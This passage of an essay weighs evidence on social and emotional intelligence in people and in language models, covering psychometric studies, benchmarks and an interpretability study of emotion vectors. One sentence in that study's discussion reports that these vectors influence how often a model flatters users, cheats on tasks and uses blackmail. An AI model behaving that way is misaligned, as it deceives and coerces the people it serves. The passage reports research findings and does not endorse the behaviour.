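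Thelma Hunt, one of the test's developers, reported in 1928 that its scores correlated .54 with a test of mental alertness, an early kind of IQ test, so the two shared about 29 per cent of their variance. By modern standards this isn't a serious weakness, though critics treated it as one. Bryan and Mayer (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences*, pooled 60 articles and found that accepted broad abilities correlate with each other at an average of .52 to .66, depending on the statistical model. Judged by Hunt's correlation alone, social intelligence would have looked like an ordinary broad ability.

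Weis and Süß report more damaging evidence, which is that the test's correlations with other social tests gave no sign that they measured the same thing. They also report that it correlated up to .70 with verbal intelligence. In 1937 Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, and Stein concluded that the test depended so much on skill with words and ideas that differences in abstract intelligence hid any differences in social intelligence.

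David Wechsler, who designed the most widely used IQ test for adults, went further than Thorndike and Stein, whose conclusion was only about the George Washington test. He thought social intelligence was just general intelligence applied to social situations. The test results do not establish this, because the test failed to measure social intelligence. Scores on a written swimming test would also correlate well with reading ability, but that would not show that swimming is a kind of reading.

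Few psychologists at the time pursued the distinction. In 1960 Lee Cronbach, a leading authority on testing, wrote that past attempts were enough to show that this line of research was "fruitless". In *'That Woman'*, Landy describes most of the research from 1920 to the early 1960s as a mindless search for anything that correlated with the George Washington test.

### Faces, cartoons and conversations

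The American psychologist J. P. Guilford classified mental abilities by five kinds of operation, four kinds of content and six kinds of product, which gave 120 combinations. One kind of content was other people's behaviour, so 30 of the 120 abilities were social. His colleagues Maureen O'Sullivan and Richard de Mille wrote 23 tests, most of which used photographs, sounds and drawings instead of text. In one, the test-taker sees three faces and chooses a fourth that expresses the same thing. In another, they fill a gap in a comic strip.

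O'Sullivan, writing in the same article as Landy, says that a battery of 47 tests yielded the factors the team had predicted. The team found no substantial correlation with general ability, and by 1970 Cronbach had softened his verdict. The research then stopped, partly because O'Sullivan had other things to do and partly because computers at the time could handle only about 30 variables at once.

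Later researchers had less success with Guilford's tests. When Ronald Riggio and colleagues gave four of them to 171 people in 1991, the scores fell on the same factor as a vocabulary test. Removing the words from a test is evidently not enough to separate it from academic ability. Choosing the missing panel of a comic strip is still a puzzle with a fixed set of options, like many IQ test items.

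Some researchers watched people deal with each other instead of giving them puzzles. In a 1984 study by Norman Frederiksen and colleagues, participants played a doctor interviewing a patient, and their performance was largely unrelated to their academic scores. A few of the correlations were negative, which makes it harder to call the skill an intelligence. In 1983, Martin Ford and Marie Tisak observed people in interviews and found that measures of social intelligence accounted for 18 per cent of the differences in how effectively people behaved, compared with 13 per cent for academic tests.

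Kang and colleagues point out a flaw in several of the studies that separated social from academic intelligence, including Ford and Tisak's. The researchers measured the two with different methods, typically written tests for academic ability and questionnaires for social ability, and scores from different methods tend to correlate weakly even when the underlying ability is the same. Researchers can check for this by measuring each ability with several methods and estimating how much each method contributes to the scores. In 1995 Wong and colleagues did so with 143 people, whom they also filmed meeting a stranger of the opposite sex. Skill at reading social cues correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (.67) than with how well people handled the meeting (.54).

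German psychologists developed the Magdeburg Test of Social Intelligence, the most thorough recent attempt to measure social intelligence. Its 22 tasks use recordings, videos, pictures and texts of real people to test three skills: understanding what people think and feel, remembering social information, and noticing it quickly. *New Findings About Social Intelligence* (2013) reports results from samples of 127 and 190 people. Social understanding was separate from academic intelligence, but social memory and social perception correlated with academic intelligence. The results did not support a general factor of social intelligence.

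Wechsler was probably right about some of what people call social intelligence. Remembering who was at a party seems to draw on the same memory as remembering a shopping list, while working out what the host thought of the guests seems to draw on something else as well. However, the samples were small for an analysis of 22 tasks, and justifying the correct answers on such tests remains a major challenge, according to the University of Wuppertal's *Social Understanding*.

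### Emotional intelligence as a broad ability

Tests of emotional intelligence have fared better. In 2014, Carolyn MacCann, Dana Joseph, Daniel Newman and Richard Roberts gave 688 college students the original MSCEIT's tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. The students also took three tests for each of five established broad abilities: reasoning with new problems, learned knowledge, mathematics, spatial ability and fluency in retrieving words from memory. The researchers compared several statistical models of how the scores might be related.

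A model with g at the top and emotional intelligence as one of the broad abilities under it fitted the scores adequately. Emotional intelligence correlated .80 with g, so g accounted for 64 per cent of its variance and left 36 per cent unexplained. If another broad ability also correlated .80 with g, the model would predict a correlation of .64 between the two, which is within the range that Bryan and Mayer found for accepted broad abilities. But a model that treated perceiving, understanding and managing emotions as three separate abilities, correlated with each other and with the rest, also fitted adequately. The study therefore supports counting emotional skills as mental abilities, but it does not settle whether they form one ability or three.

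A finding that depends on a single emotional test could reflect only how that test was written or scored. In 2020 Thomas Evans and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 830 people and different tests. They measured emotional intelligence with two sets of short scenarios and a test in which people choose a word for the expression in a pair of eyes. They also found that emotional intelligence fitted among the broad abilities.

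The largest body of evidence comes from *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (2021), in which Bryan and Mayer pooled 2,322 correlations from 87 studies. They sorted the tests into three groups. Tests about people covered emotional, social and personal intelligence (skill at reasoning about personality). Tests about things covered numbers, shapes and abstract patterns. Mixed tests, such as vocabulary and reading, concerned both.

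They also corrected the correlations for unreliability by dividing each one by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. At the average reliabilities in these studies, .63 for social tests and .74 for emotional tests, an observed correlation of .16 becomes about .23. The table gives the corrected averages.

| | People | Mixed | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .43 | .36 | .29 |
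| Mixed | .36 | .62 | .43 |
| Things | .29 | .43 | .74 |

Tests about people correlated more highly with each other than with tests about things, and Bryan and Mayer conclude that people-centred abilities form a distinct group. Mayer has a stake in this conclusion because he co-developed the MSCEIT and proposed personal intelligence.

The .43 is weak support for the conclusion because only 24 of the 1,085 correlations it averages compare different kinds of people-centred ability. Another 621 are between two social tests, and 440 are between two emotional tests. The average therefore mainly shows that tests of the same kind correlate, and is little evidence of whether social and emotional scores go together.

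The 24 correlations aren't evidence of a single family either. Social and emotional tests correlated only .23, no higher than social tests did with tests about things. Emotional and personal intelligence correlated .70, but this figure comes from three correlations, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from .40 to .87. Bryan and Mayer accept that these two may turn out to be a single ability.

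The evidence for a separate ability is stronger for emotional intelligence than for social intelligence. Emotional tests correlated .50 with each other, .35 with tests of learned knowledge, and between .17 and .29 with the different kinds of test about things. Social tests, on average, correlated slightly more with tests of learned knowledge (.38) than with each other (.33). Critics found the same weakness in the George Washington test. The averages for social tests cover many different tests, though, and may hide a few good ones.

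Even emotional intelligence may be less unified than its name implies. Tests of recognising emotions in faces and voices correlated .57 with each other, and broad tests such as the MSCEIT correlated .52 with each other, but the two groups correlated only .33.

### Predicting grades and work

If emotional skill is a separate ability, it should help predict how people do in life beyond what IQ and personality tests predict. It helps a little in predicting grades. In 2020, MacCann and colleagues pooled 158 publications covering more than 42,000 students. Scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence correlated .24 with academic performance and explained 1.7 per cent of the differences in performance beyond intelligence and personality. Understanding and managing emotions explained more when considered separately, at 3.9 and 3.6 per cent respectively. These gains are close to the 2 to 6 per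 cent typical of accepted broad abilities.

Schneider and colleagues report that, in courses that involve reasoning about people, personal intelligence explained 2 to 4 per cent of the differences in grades beyond those explained by scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Bryan and Mayer add that it did not do so in science and engineering courses. This is better evidence of a separate ability than a gain in every subject would be, because a test that only measured some extra general intelligence should also help to predict physics grades.

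A new test can slightly improve predictions even when it measures no new ability. Suppose that patients' ratings of nurses depend on general intelligence and luck, and correlate .50 with intelligence. A hospital gives its nurses a short vocabulary test and a tact test. Each test correlates .70 with general intelligence and otherwise reflects only random error. Each alone explains about 12 per cent of the differences in ratings, but together they explain about 16 per cent. The tact test adds 4 points only because two imperfect measures of intelligence are better than one. Bryan and Mayer acknowledge this problem, which is worst when researchers control for intelligence with one short test.

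The evidence about work is weaker and more sharply disputed. Antonakis (2015), a leadership researcher, notes in *Emotional Intelligence* that the MSCEIT's publisher claimed emotional intelligence accounts for between a quarter and nearly half of all job success. Antonakis cites several analyses of pooled studies that found little or no support for this claim. Joseph and Newman (2010) found that ability tests of emotional intelligence added only a little to what intelligence and personality tests predicted, and Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2011) found that they added nothing.

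Joseph and Newman also found that emotional intelligence predicted better performance in jobs that require workers to manage the feelings they show, such as nursing, and worse performance in other jobs. An average over all jobs therefore hides a benefit in the jobs where one would expect it. The negative result is harder to explain, but an emotionally skilled accountant might do worse if attending to other people's feelings takes time away from the accounts.

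Antonakis argues that these analyses still favored emotional intelligence too much because they underestimated how well general intelligence predicts job performance. Joseph and Newman used a correlation of .47, and he thinks the true figure is about .70. But in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for the fact that employers hire only some applicants, and they estimated the correlation at .31. If general intelligence explains less of job performance than Antonakis thought, there is more left for other abilities to explain, but that doesn't show that emotional intelligence explains it.

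### The case for redundancy

Antonakis and the psychologist Marina Fiori also questioned whether the MSCEIT measures an ability. In 2011 they gave it to 149 people, along with tests of intelligence and personality, and did not find the general factor of emotional intelligence that its developers had proposed. They also argued that intelligence and personality together account for too much of the variation in scores.

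Defenders reply that the overlap is modest. Schneider and colleagues put the correlation between emotional and verbal intelligence at about .35, and say that none of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) correlates above .30 with emotional intelligence. But small overlaps can add up. If emotional intelligence correlated .35 with verbal ability and .30 with each of the five traits, and these six measures were unrelated to each other, together they would account for about 57 per cent of the variation in emotional intelligence scores. The real figure should be lower, since .30 is a ceiling for each trait and the traits are partly related. Both sides' figures can still be correct, because defenders report the overlap with each measure separately and critics report the overlap with all of them combined.

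Fiori and Antonakis also tested whether the MSCEIT predicts how people handle emotional information in practice. In a 2012 experiment, 85 people looked at pairs of emotional faces, attended to one and ignored the other, and then decided as fast as possible whether a string of letters was a word. More intelligent people and people more open to experience responded faster, but none of the MSCEIT scores predicted speed. With 85 people, however, a correlation below about .21 would usually have gone undetected, and the task required quick attention, a small part of what the MSCEIT is supposed to cover.

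Antonakis also gives a theoretical reason to expect redundancy. He argues that people handle emotions by learning rules, such as being sympathetic to an employee who is upset about a failure. General intelligence is largely the ability to learn, and he sees no reason why it should matter whether the rules concern emotions or anything else. This account adds a mechanism to Wechsler's view and predicts that two people of equal intelligence and equal experience will have equal emotional skill. The 36 per cent of emotional intelligence that g didn't explain in the 2014 study is some evidence against this prediction, but it could also reflect differences in experience or personality, which that study was not designed to separate from ability.

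Some of his criticism is about the tests rather than the ability. He accepts that people differ in how well they manage emotions and that this matters, but says existing tests measure what people know about emotions, not what they do in the moment. A nurse may pick the best remark from a list of four and still say the wrong thing to a patient who is shouting at her.

### People and other systems

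All this evidence concerns differences among people, and a correlation describes a group, not any one member. If a hospital trained its nurses until they were all equally tactful, tact would not correlate with anything among them, though each nurse would still be tactful. The claim that emotional intelligence is a broad ability is about how skills vary across people, so nobody can check it by examining one person.

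For the same reason, the correlations among people's scores don't determine what another kind of system can do. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but a calculator does arithmetic and has no vocabulary. Two of the six criteria can't apply to a calculator, because it doesn't develop with age and natural selection didn't shape it. This isn't a flaw in the criteria, which Schneider and colleagues wrote to classify human abilities, but it means that a system can fail to meet them and still have the skill.

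Researchers can look for the same structure in another species, but they have to test that species, because human data cannot show whether it has a general factor or how much of the difference in scores the factor would explain. In 2016 Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams tested 68 border collies on finding their way round a barrier, following a pointing hand and choosing the larger of two portions of food. Dogs that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a general factor accounted for 17 per cent of the differences in their scores.

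Human correlations add to a functional definition by letting us estimate one skill from another. Bryan and Mayer report a correlation of .33 between recognising emotions and broader emotional skill, which implies that someone in the top 2 or 3 per cent at reading faces and voices would on average be at about the 75th percentile on the broader tests. This estimate doesn't carry over to a dog or a machine that reads faces equally well, so researchers would have to test its broader skill directly.

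## Machines that score well on emotional and social tests

Language models can take the emotional and social tests that psychologists wrote for people, and they usually outscore people on the written ones. Anyone who defines emotional intelligence purely by performance must either accept that these models have some or explain what the tests leave out.

An early version of ChatGPT scored above the human average on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, which marks answers for complexity. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result for judgements about how to act in social situations.

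### Six models and five tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores come from the test developers' original studies, which used groups of 112 to 200 people, many of them students.

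| Test | What it asks | Where the right answers come from | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) | Which of four actions would help someone in a bad situation most | Experts | 52% | 78% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) | Which emotion a situation will probably cause | Appraisal theory | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) | Which two emotions a character in a longer story feels | Research on the signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% |
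| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), Regulation | Which two of four thoughts you would have when upset at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 56% | 86% |
| GECo, Management | Which of five ways you would treat an upset colleague | A theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

In one STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose whether he feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Every model beat the human average on every test, and overall the models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored more than two standard deviations above the human average, which would put a person in the top 2 or 3 per cent.

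The two GECo tests compare people and models less fairly than the other tests, because they ask what the test-taker would think or do. Someone who admits that she would brood over her boss's complaint loses marks even if she knows that brooding doesn't help. A model has no such habits to report. On the Regulation test, choosing two thoughts at random earns 50 per cent on average, so the human score of 56 per cent is barely better than guessing, and it seems unlikely that people know so little about coping.

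Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, 105 scenarios in all, with answers. When 434 people compared these with the originals, they judged that 88 per cent of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original. Another 467 people each took both versions of one test, averaging 62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on the new versions.

The match is weaker on individual tests. People scored 69 per cent on the original STEM and 93 on the new one, but 68 on the original GEMOK-Blends and 47 on its replacement, so the averages agree largely because one new test was much easier than the original and another much harder. ChatGPT-4 had also set the answer key, so a low human score could mean that people misread the stories or that the key was wrong. People rated the new GEMOK stories less clear than the old ones, at 74 out of 100 against 86, which suggests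 that the low score was partly due to the questions.

Still, people who did well on an original test tended to do well on its replacement, with an average correlation of .46, so the model had written questions that measured something similar. Writing such questions takes more than picking answers from a list, but Schlegel and colleagues conclude that test developers would need to try out the model's questions and discard the bad ones.

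### From multiple choice to conversation

Antonakis criticized tests of emotional intelligence for measuring what people know and not what they do in the moment. The same criticism applies to tests of models, and several research teams have responded by testing models in conversation.

*HEART* (2026) took 300 conversations in which someone was seeking emotional support and collected possible next replies from people and from 16 models. Human judges, who didn't know where the replies came from, preferred the model's reply in 46.8 per cent of comparisons and the person's in 35.8 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. The leading models lost this advantage in 20 conversations where the seeker was angry or refused help. In those, the human helpers more often named the tension or set a limit, while the models kept reassuring. Twenty conversations is a small sample, and the company behind the study,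 Hippocratic AI, makes voice agents for healthcare, and its own model ranked second. The judges were also onlookers, so they could assess how supportive a reply sounded but not whether it helped.

The models' scores on this test correlated .70 with their scores on a general benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, though with only 15 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about .3 to .9. The correlation recalls the dispute over whether emotional intelligence is distinct from general intelligence in people.

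Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, found a wide gap between recognising feelings and responding to them. They wrote 480 questions and dialogue tasks in English and Chinese and tested nine models on them. GPT-5 came second on the questions in both languages, but in open conversation it came eighth in English and last in Chinese. Kimi K2, a Chinese model that scored much lower on the questions, came first in English conversation. In one example, a user described cooking an anniversary dinner for her husband, who came home late without a gift, though he had remembered a colleague's wife's birthday. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed solutions. The reply from Doubao, another Chinese model, put into words what she had only implied, that he could remember a colleague's occasion and forget hers.

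All nine models were worse at recognising hidden emotions than surface ones. In English, the best score was 38 per cent for hidden emotions, compared with 60 per cent for surface emotions. In one example, a junior employee responded to vague criticism from a senior one by asking whether he had any specific suggestions. Most models read the question as hurt, while the test's developers read it as restrained dislike.

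*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses participants' own answers as the answer key. Eleven Americans held 200 conversations with chatbots and recorded at each turn what they felt and which of three replies they preferred. Eleven models then tried to predict these records. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies the person preferred, but was right only 64.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Five models' rankings of the three replies had, on average, a slightly negative correlation with participants' preferences. The comparison is harsher than it looks because one of the three replies was the participant's own draft, which people may favour just because they wrote it. Opus 4.7 was also the worst of the eleven at answering yes-or-no questions about how the person had wanted the chatbot to behave. A model's rank on one emotional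 skill did little to predict its rank on another.

The most demanding of these tests takes place in a simulated clothes shop. *From Vision to Interaction* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models as shop assistants that see customers, walk up to them, talk, gesture and try to sell. Other AI models play the customers, and the program keeps a running record of each customer's mood and wish to buy, so the examiner can check the assistant's guesses against it.

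| Model | Customers' feelings read correctly | Customers' intentions read correctly | Customers who bought something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.7% | 80.9% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 63.6% | 74.2% | 21.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro was best at reading the customers, while Opus 4.6 sold to the most customers despite being the worst of the twelve models at reading feelings. In the published figures for all twelve, sales had a correlation of about −.5 with reading feelings and about +.5 with reading intentions. With only twelve models, either correlation could be due to chance, but there is no sign that models that read feelings better sold more. Some failures had nothing to do with feelings. For example, when three customers came in, a model might wait outside a fitting room while the other customers gave up and left.

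AI plays these customers, though their recorded attitudes correlated .72 with the ratings of people who put themselves in the customer's place. The models' ranking also shifted somewhat depending on which AI played the customers. Success in the shop is measured by sales, so a pushy assistant may do well by selling two coats to a customer who can't decide between six and later regrets buying both.

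### Predicting what most people would say

A sceptic can accept these scores and still deny that they show emotional intelligence. Language models learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of human writing, so they ought to be good at predicting what people say. That ability is enough for a top score under consensus scoring, even if a model has no more insight into feelings than the crowd has.

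This objection does not seem to apply to Schlegel and colleagues' results, because the correct answers on most of their tests come from theories or research, and in one case from experts. A model that only repeated popular opinion should lose marks wherever that opinion differs from the theory.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because someone who always gives the most popular answer can score much higher than the average person. Suppose that 45 per cent of people choose the right one of five answers to each question, and the rest split evenly among the four wrong ones, at about 14 per cent each. The average person scores 45 per cent, but someone who always gives the most popular answer scores 100. On real tests the wrong answers cluster, so that score would be lower, but it could easily exceed the average person's 56 per cent, and perhaps the models' 81. Schlegel and colleagues compared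 the models with the average person, but comparing them with the most popular answer to each question would be a fairer test of insight. They also found that the models tended to succeed on the questions that people found easy, with a correlation of .46. Models that predict the crowd would show this pattern, but so would models that use the same clues as people and use them better.

Knowing what most people would say is still a considerable skill, and a nurse who had it would rarely misjudge an ordinary patient. It fails where most people are wrong, such as with a patient who hides his fear well. Lv and colleagues' models did worst on hidden emotions, which fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because people may find those questions hard too.

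### Whether the models had seen the questions

The complete lists of questions for the STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends are online, so they may be in a model's training data. If they are, a high score might reflect memory. In the extreme case, the model would resemble Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table.

The scores are evidence against memorisation. The models outscored people by 26 percentage points on the STEM, 18 each on the STEU and GEMOK-Blends, and 30 on the two GECo tests, even though copyright protects the GECo Regulation questions and Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of them. If the models had memorised the answers, their lead should have been larger on the published questions. This comparison is rough, because people may have scored lower on the GECo tests because they answered candidly. Memorised answers also wouldn't help a model write 105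 new scenarios or reply in a conversation that took place after its training.

Exposure to the theory behind a test is harder to rule out. The STEU takes its answers from appraisal theory, and the models' training data presumably includes a great deal about it. A psychology student who had read the same material would also do well, and nobody would call that cheating. For someone who measures skill, how the student or the model acquired it doesn't matter. But Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, and by that definition the amount of reading matters. Language models are trained on far more text than any student could read in a lifetime.

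### Whether a score means the same thing in a model

Psychologists validate tests on people, but a person's score and a model's score are comparable only if the same rule connects scores to ability in both groups, a condition statisticians call measurement invariance. Suppose a person's score for tact is, on average, 20 plus half her real tact, so that a score of 70 implies tact of 100. If a model's score were 65 plus a tenth of its real tact, the same 70 would imply tact of only 50. According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), nobody can treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's without first checking this condition.

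Questionnaires fail the check badly when language models answer them. People who agree that they are calm tend to disagree that they are easily upset, so their scores on oppositely worded questions correlate negatively, at −.69 to −.82. In language models, according to *GYROval* (2026), the same correlations run from +.61 to +.81, so models that tend to agree with a statement also tend to agree with its opposite. Such biases account for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people's. Human tests of emotional skill have had a milder version of the problem. The original MSCEIT used rating scales in three of its four areas, and Mayer and colleagues accept that some of the differences in its scores came from the way people use such scales.

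The tests in Schlegel and colleagues' study have right answers, so a tendency to agree doesn't raise a model's score. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests that when a test's usual structure breaks down in a model, the reason may be that the method doesn't suit models, not that they lack the ability. Human groups can also fail to meet strict invariance. *GYROval* cites an index of social values that isn't equivalent across countries, though researchers still use it to compare them.

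For a purely functional definition, the force of the objection depends on which function is meant. If the function is answering these particular questions, 81 per cent is better than 56 and the objection has no force. It matters when a hospital uses the 81 to predict how the model will treat a frightened patient. Among people that prediction has some basis, because those who understand emotions well also tend to manage them well. The conversations and the simulated shop suggest that these skills are much less closely related in models, so a hospital would have to test the skill it wants.

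### Knowing the right reply and giving it for years

Much of what people value in emotional skill, such as remembering to call a friend, shows only over months, and most tests of models last an hour at most. In *EmoHarbor* (2026), where a simulated user has an inner life that the model must discover, almost all the models did better at sounding empathic and human than at solving the user's problem, improving the user's mood or adapting to the individual. According to *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026), methods that make models better at reasoning about other people's thoughts help in tasks that people value for the experience, but not in tasks with a goal to reach.

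Asking users doesn't fully solve the problem either. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) notes that ratings for empathy and helpfulness don't directly measure what a reply does, such as endorsing the user's view. A man who is furious with his sister may feel well supported by a chatbot that agrees she is selfish, yet be estranged from her a year later.

Researchers have measured closeness better than any other part of a relationship. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 492 participants exchanged answers to set questions by text. Some questions were small talk, and others asked about treasured memories and deeply held values (The Debrief, *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections*). On the personal questions, people felt closer to a partner with AI-written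 replies than to one with human-written replies, but only if they believed the partner was human. The AI's replies also disclosed more about the supposed speaker, and more disclosure went with greater closeness (*Study finds emotional bonds with AI can rival human conversation*). If the function is making someone feel close in a short exchange, the AI performed it better than people did. But the memories it shared were not its own, so it falls short by any standard of success that includes honesty.

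These exchanges were short and scripted, so they don't show how a model would do in the second year of a relationship. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but less clearly one of the functional definition. Being a good friend for ten years is also a function, though it covers many conditions and takes a long time to assess. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) describes early tests that follow a model through repeated encounters and check what it forgets. Schlegel and colleagues think models have an advantage in long relationships because they don't get tired or moody. They may be right about patience, but a relationship also requires changing approach when reassurance has stopped working, and the leading models in *HEART* were no better than people at that.

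### Managing feelings one may not have

The ability model of emotional intelligence includes managing one's own emotions, which a system without feelings seems unable to do, however long the test lasts. The GECo Regulation test describes a boss who ignores your success and complains about your other work, says that you are very irritated, and asks what you think. Picking the helpful thoughts demonstrates knowledge of how an irritated person should think, but a model that feels no irritation has not managed any.

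Some philosophers and psychologists say the same of empathy. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather have argued that empathic AI in medicine faces an obstacle in principle. On their account, a doctor notices what matters to a patient because his distress moves her, so feeling is part of how empathy works. The psychologist Anat Perry adds that empathy is valuable because it requires giving something up. A friend who sits up with you has chosen you over sleep, while a program that could do the same for a million people at once makes no such choice. Kleinert and colleagues' result gives this some support, since the AI's advantage disappeared when people knew they were talking to an AI.

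Someone who holds only the functional definition can accept all of this and distinguish two senses of "empathy". Knowing what others feel and responding well is one function, often called cognitive empathy, and sharing the feeling is something else. Schlegel and colleagues claim only cognitive empathy for ChatGPT-4. Michael Inzlicht and colleagues go further and argue that people can benefit from expressions of empathy whether or not there is any feeling behind them. A crying patient may prefer a calm nurse who helps to a distressed one who doesn't. But if the doctor's feeling guides her attention, a system without it should miss things that she catches. Performance tests could therefore settle the dispute so far as it concerns results.

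Functionalists about the mind would say that a model was afraid if something inside it played the causal role of fear, by arising in response to danger, narrowing attention, favouring escape and making bad outcomes seem likelier. They would have to examine the model's internal workings to find out whether anything did.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the internal workings of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the numbers the model computes internally while processing each story, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a pattern of numbers, or vector, for each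 emotion. The vector for "desperate", for example, is more active in stories about desperation than in others. After removing variation that also appeared in neutral text, they could measure how active each vector was in any new text.

The vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model messages from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, varying only the dose. The emotion vectors' activity changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

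The vectors also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and worked out a preference score for each. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting tables 1,374, and helping to defraud old people 583. Activities that made the "blissful" vector more active tended to score higher, with a correlation of .71. To test whether the vector caused the higher scores, the researchers added it while the model read about some of the activities. This raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Other experiments found that the vectors influence how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks and uses blackmail.

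Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and say the results don't imply any subjective experience. They measured patterns associated with emotion words and the effect of those patterns on the model's output. Unlike a mood, the patterns follow whichever emotion matters at each point in the text, including a user's or a fictional character's. The researchers found no lasting activity representing the model's own emotional state, although the model can look back at earlier text to keep track of one.

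By functionalist standards, then, the role is only partly filled. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation together, while the patterns in Claude change its output without doing this. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that human writing already contains the relations between fear, anger and shame, so a model trained to predict that writing would learn them whether or not it had emotions of its own. To be evidence of the model's own emotions, its emotional patterns would have to depend on its own history and circumstances in ways that the emotion concepts in its training text can't fully explain. Even this would not satisfy critics of functionalism, who think a state could play the whole role of fear without anything being felt.

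The experiments suggest what managing its own emotions could mean for a machine. If a vector for desperation makes a model more likely to cheat, a model that detected this pattern in itself and weakened it before acting would be doing something like what an angry nurse does when she counts to ten. In the experiments, however, it was the researchers, Sofroniew and colleagues, who managed the patterns by adding or removing them.

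## The objection that the concept becomes too broad, and the replies

Some critics are suspicious of any definition under which language models have emotional intelligence, because they think a term that broad is no longer very informative.

Psychologists worried that the concept of intelligence was becoming too broad when applied to people before the same worry arose about machines. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* (2022) lists proposals for leadership, cultural, consumer, marketer and mating intelligence, most of them without satisfactory evidence. Sfetcu (2020), in *Critique of Emotional Intelligence in Organizations*, quotes the British psychologist Hans Eysenck, who considered Goleman's work a prime example of the absurdity of "the tendency to class almost any type of behavior as an 'intelligence'".

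Critics who call the concept diluted usually make one or more of five arguments, and a reply to one often does not answer the others.

### Thermostats, missiles and knives

If performing a function well is enough for intelligence, then a kitchen knife is intelligent at cutting, a thermostat at keeping a room at 20 degrees, and a heat-seeking missile at hitting aircraft that try to dodge it. The argument isn't limited to devices designed for a purpose. A brick is very good at staying in place, and for any object one can find a function that it performs perfectly. Everything is then intelligent at something, so calling a thing intelligent gives no information about it.

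The usual answer is that intelligence comes in degrees. Everything has a height, but "tall" is still a useful word. Suppose an examiner sets 1,000 different tasks and weights them equally. A thermostat that does one perfectly and fails the rest scores 0.001 out of 1, while a person who gets half marks on most of them scores several hundred times as much. John McCarthy accepted a similarly broad concept of belief, arguing in 1979 that even a thermostat has three beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right). He thought this was a legitimate way to talk, though nobody needs it to understand thermostats.

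This answer protects a definition of general intelligence but does much less for a definition of emotional intelligence, which covers only one domain. If the only task counted is keeping a room at 20 degrees, the thermostat's score rises from 0.001 to 1, higher than any person could score by adjusting the radiator valve by hand. A definition of emotional intelligence narrows the tasks in the same way, to those that involve emotions. Anyone who excludes the thermostat by requiring a wide range of tasks can't consistently drop that requirement when judging the nurse's emotional intelligence.

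It is better to ask how much situations within the domain vary. A frightened man who jokes and an angry child need different handling, and no nurse has met every kind of patient. A thermostat responds only to whether the temperature is too low, too high or about right, and a knife doesn't respond to its surroundings at all. If intelligence in a domain requires coping with varied situations, both fail, and so would a nurse who said the same soothing sentence to everybody.

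The missile is harder to exclude because it detects where the target is heading and corrects its course. Soldiers have called guided weapons "smart" for decades, and shops use the same word for a thermostat that learns when the household gets up. People evidently don't mind attributing a little intelligence to a device if it adjusts to something, and several writers have tried to turn that condition into a rule.

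The argument from triviality succeeds against a definition that accepts any function at all. By Carnap's standards, such a definition has the same fault as Chen's 100-metre race, because hardly anyone uses "intelligent" in a sense that applies to a brick.

### Plato's pruning knife

Even if the definition excludes bricks, "intelligent" might mean no more than "good at", and the functional definition would then only rename a very old idea.

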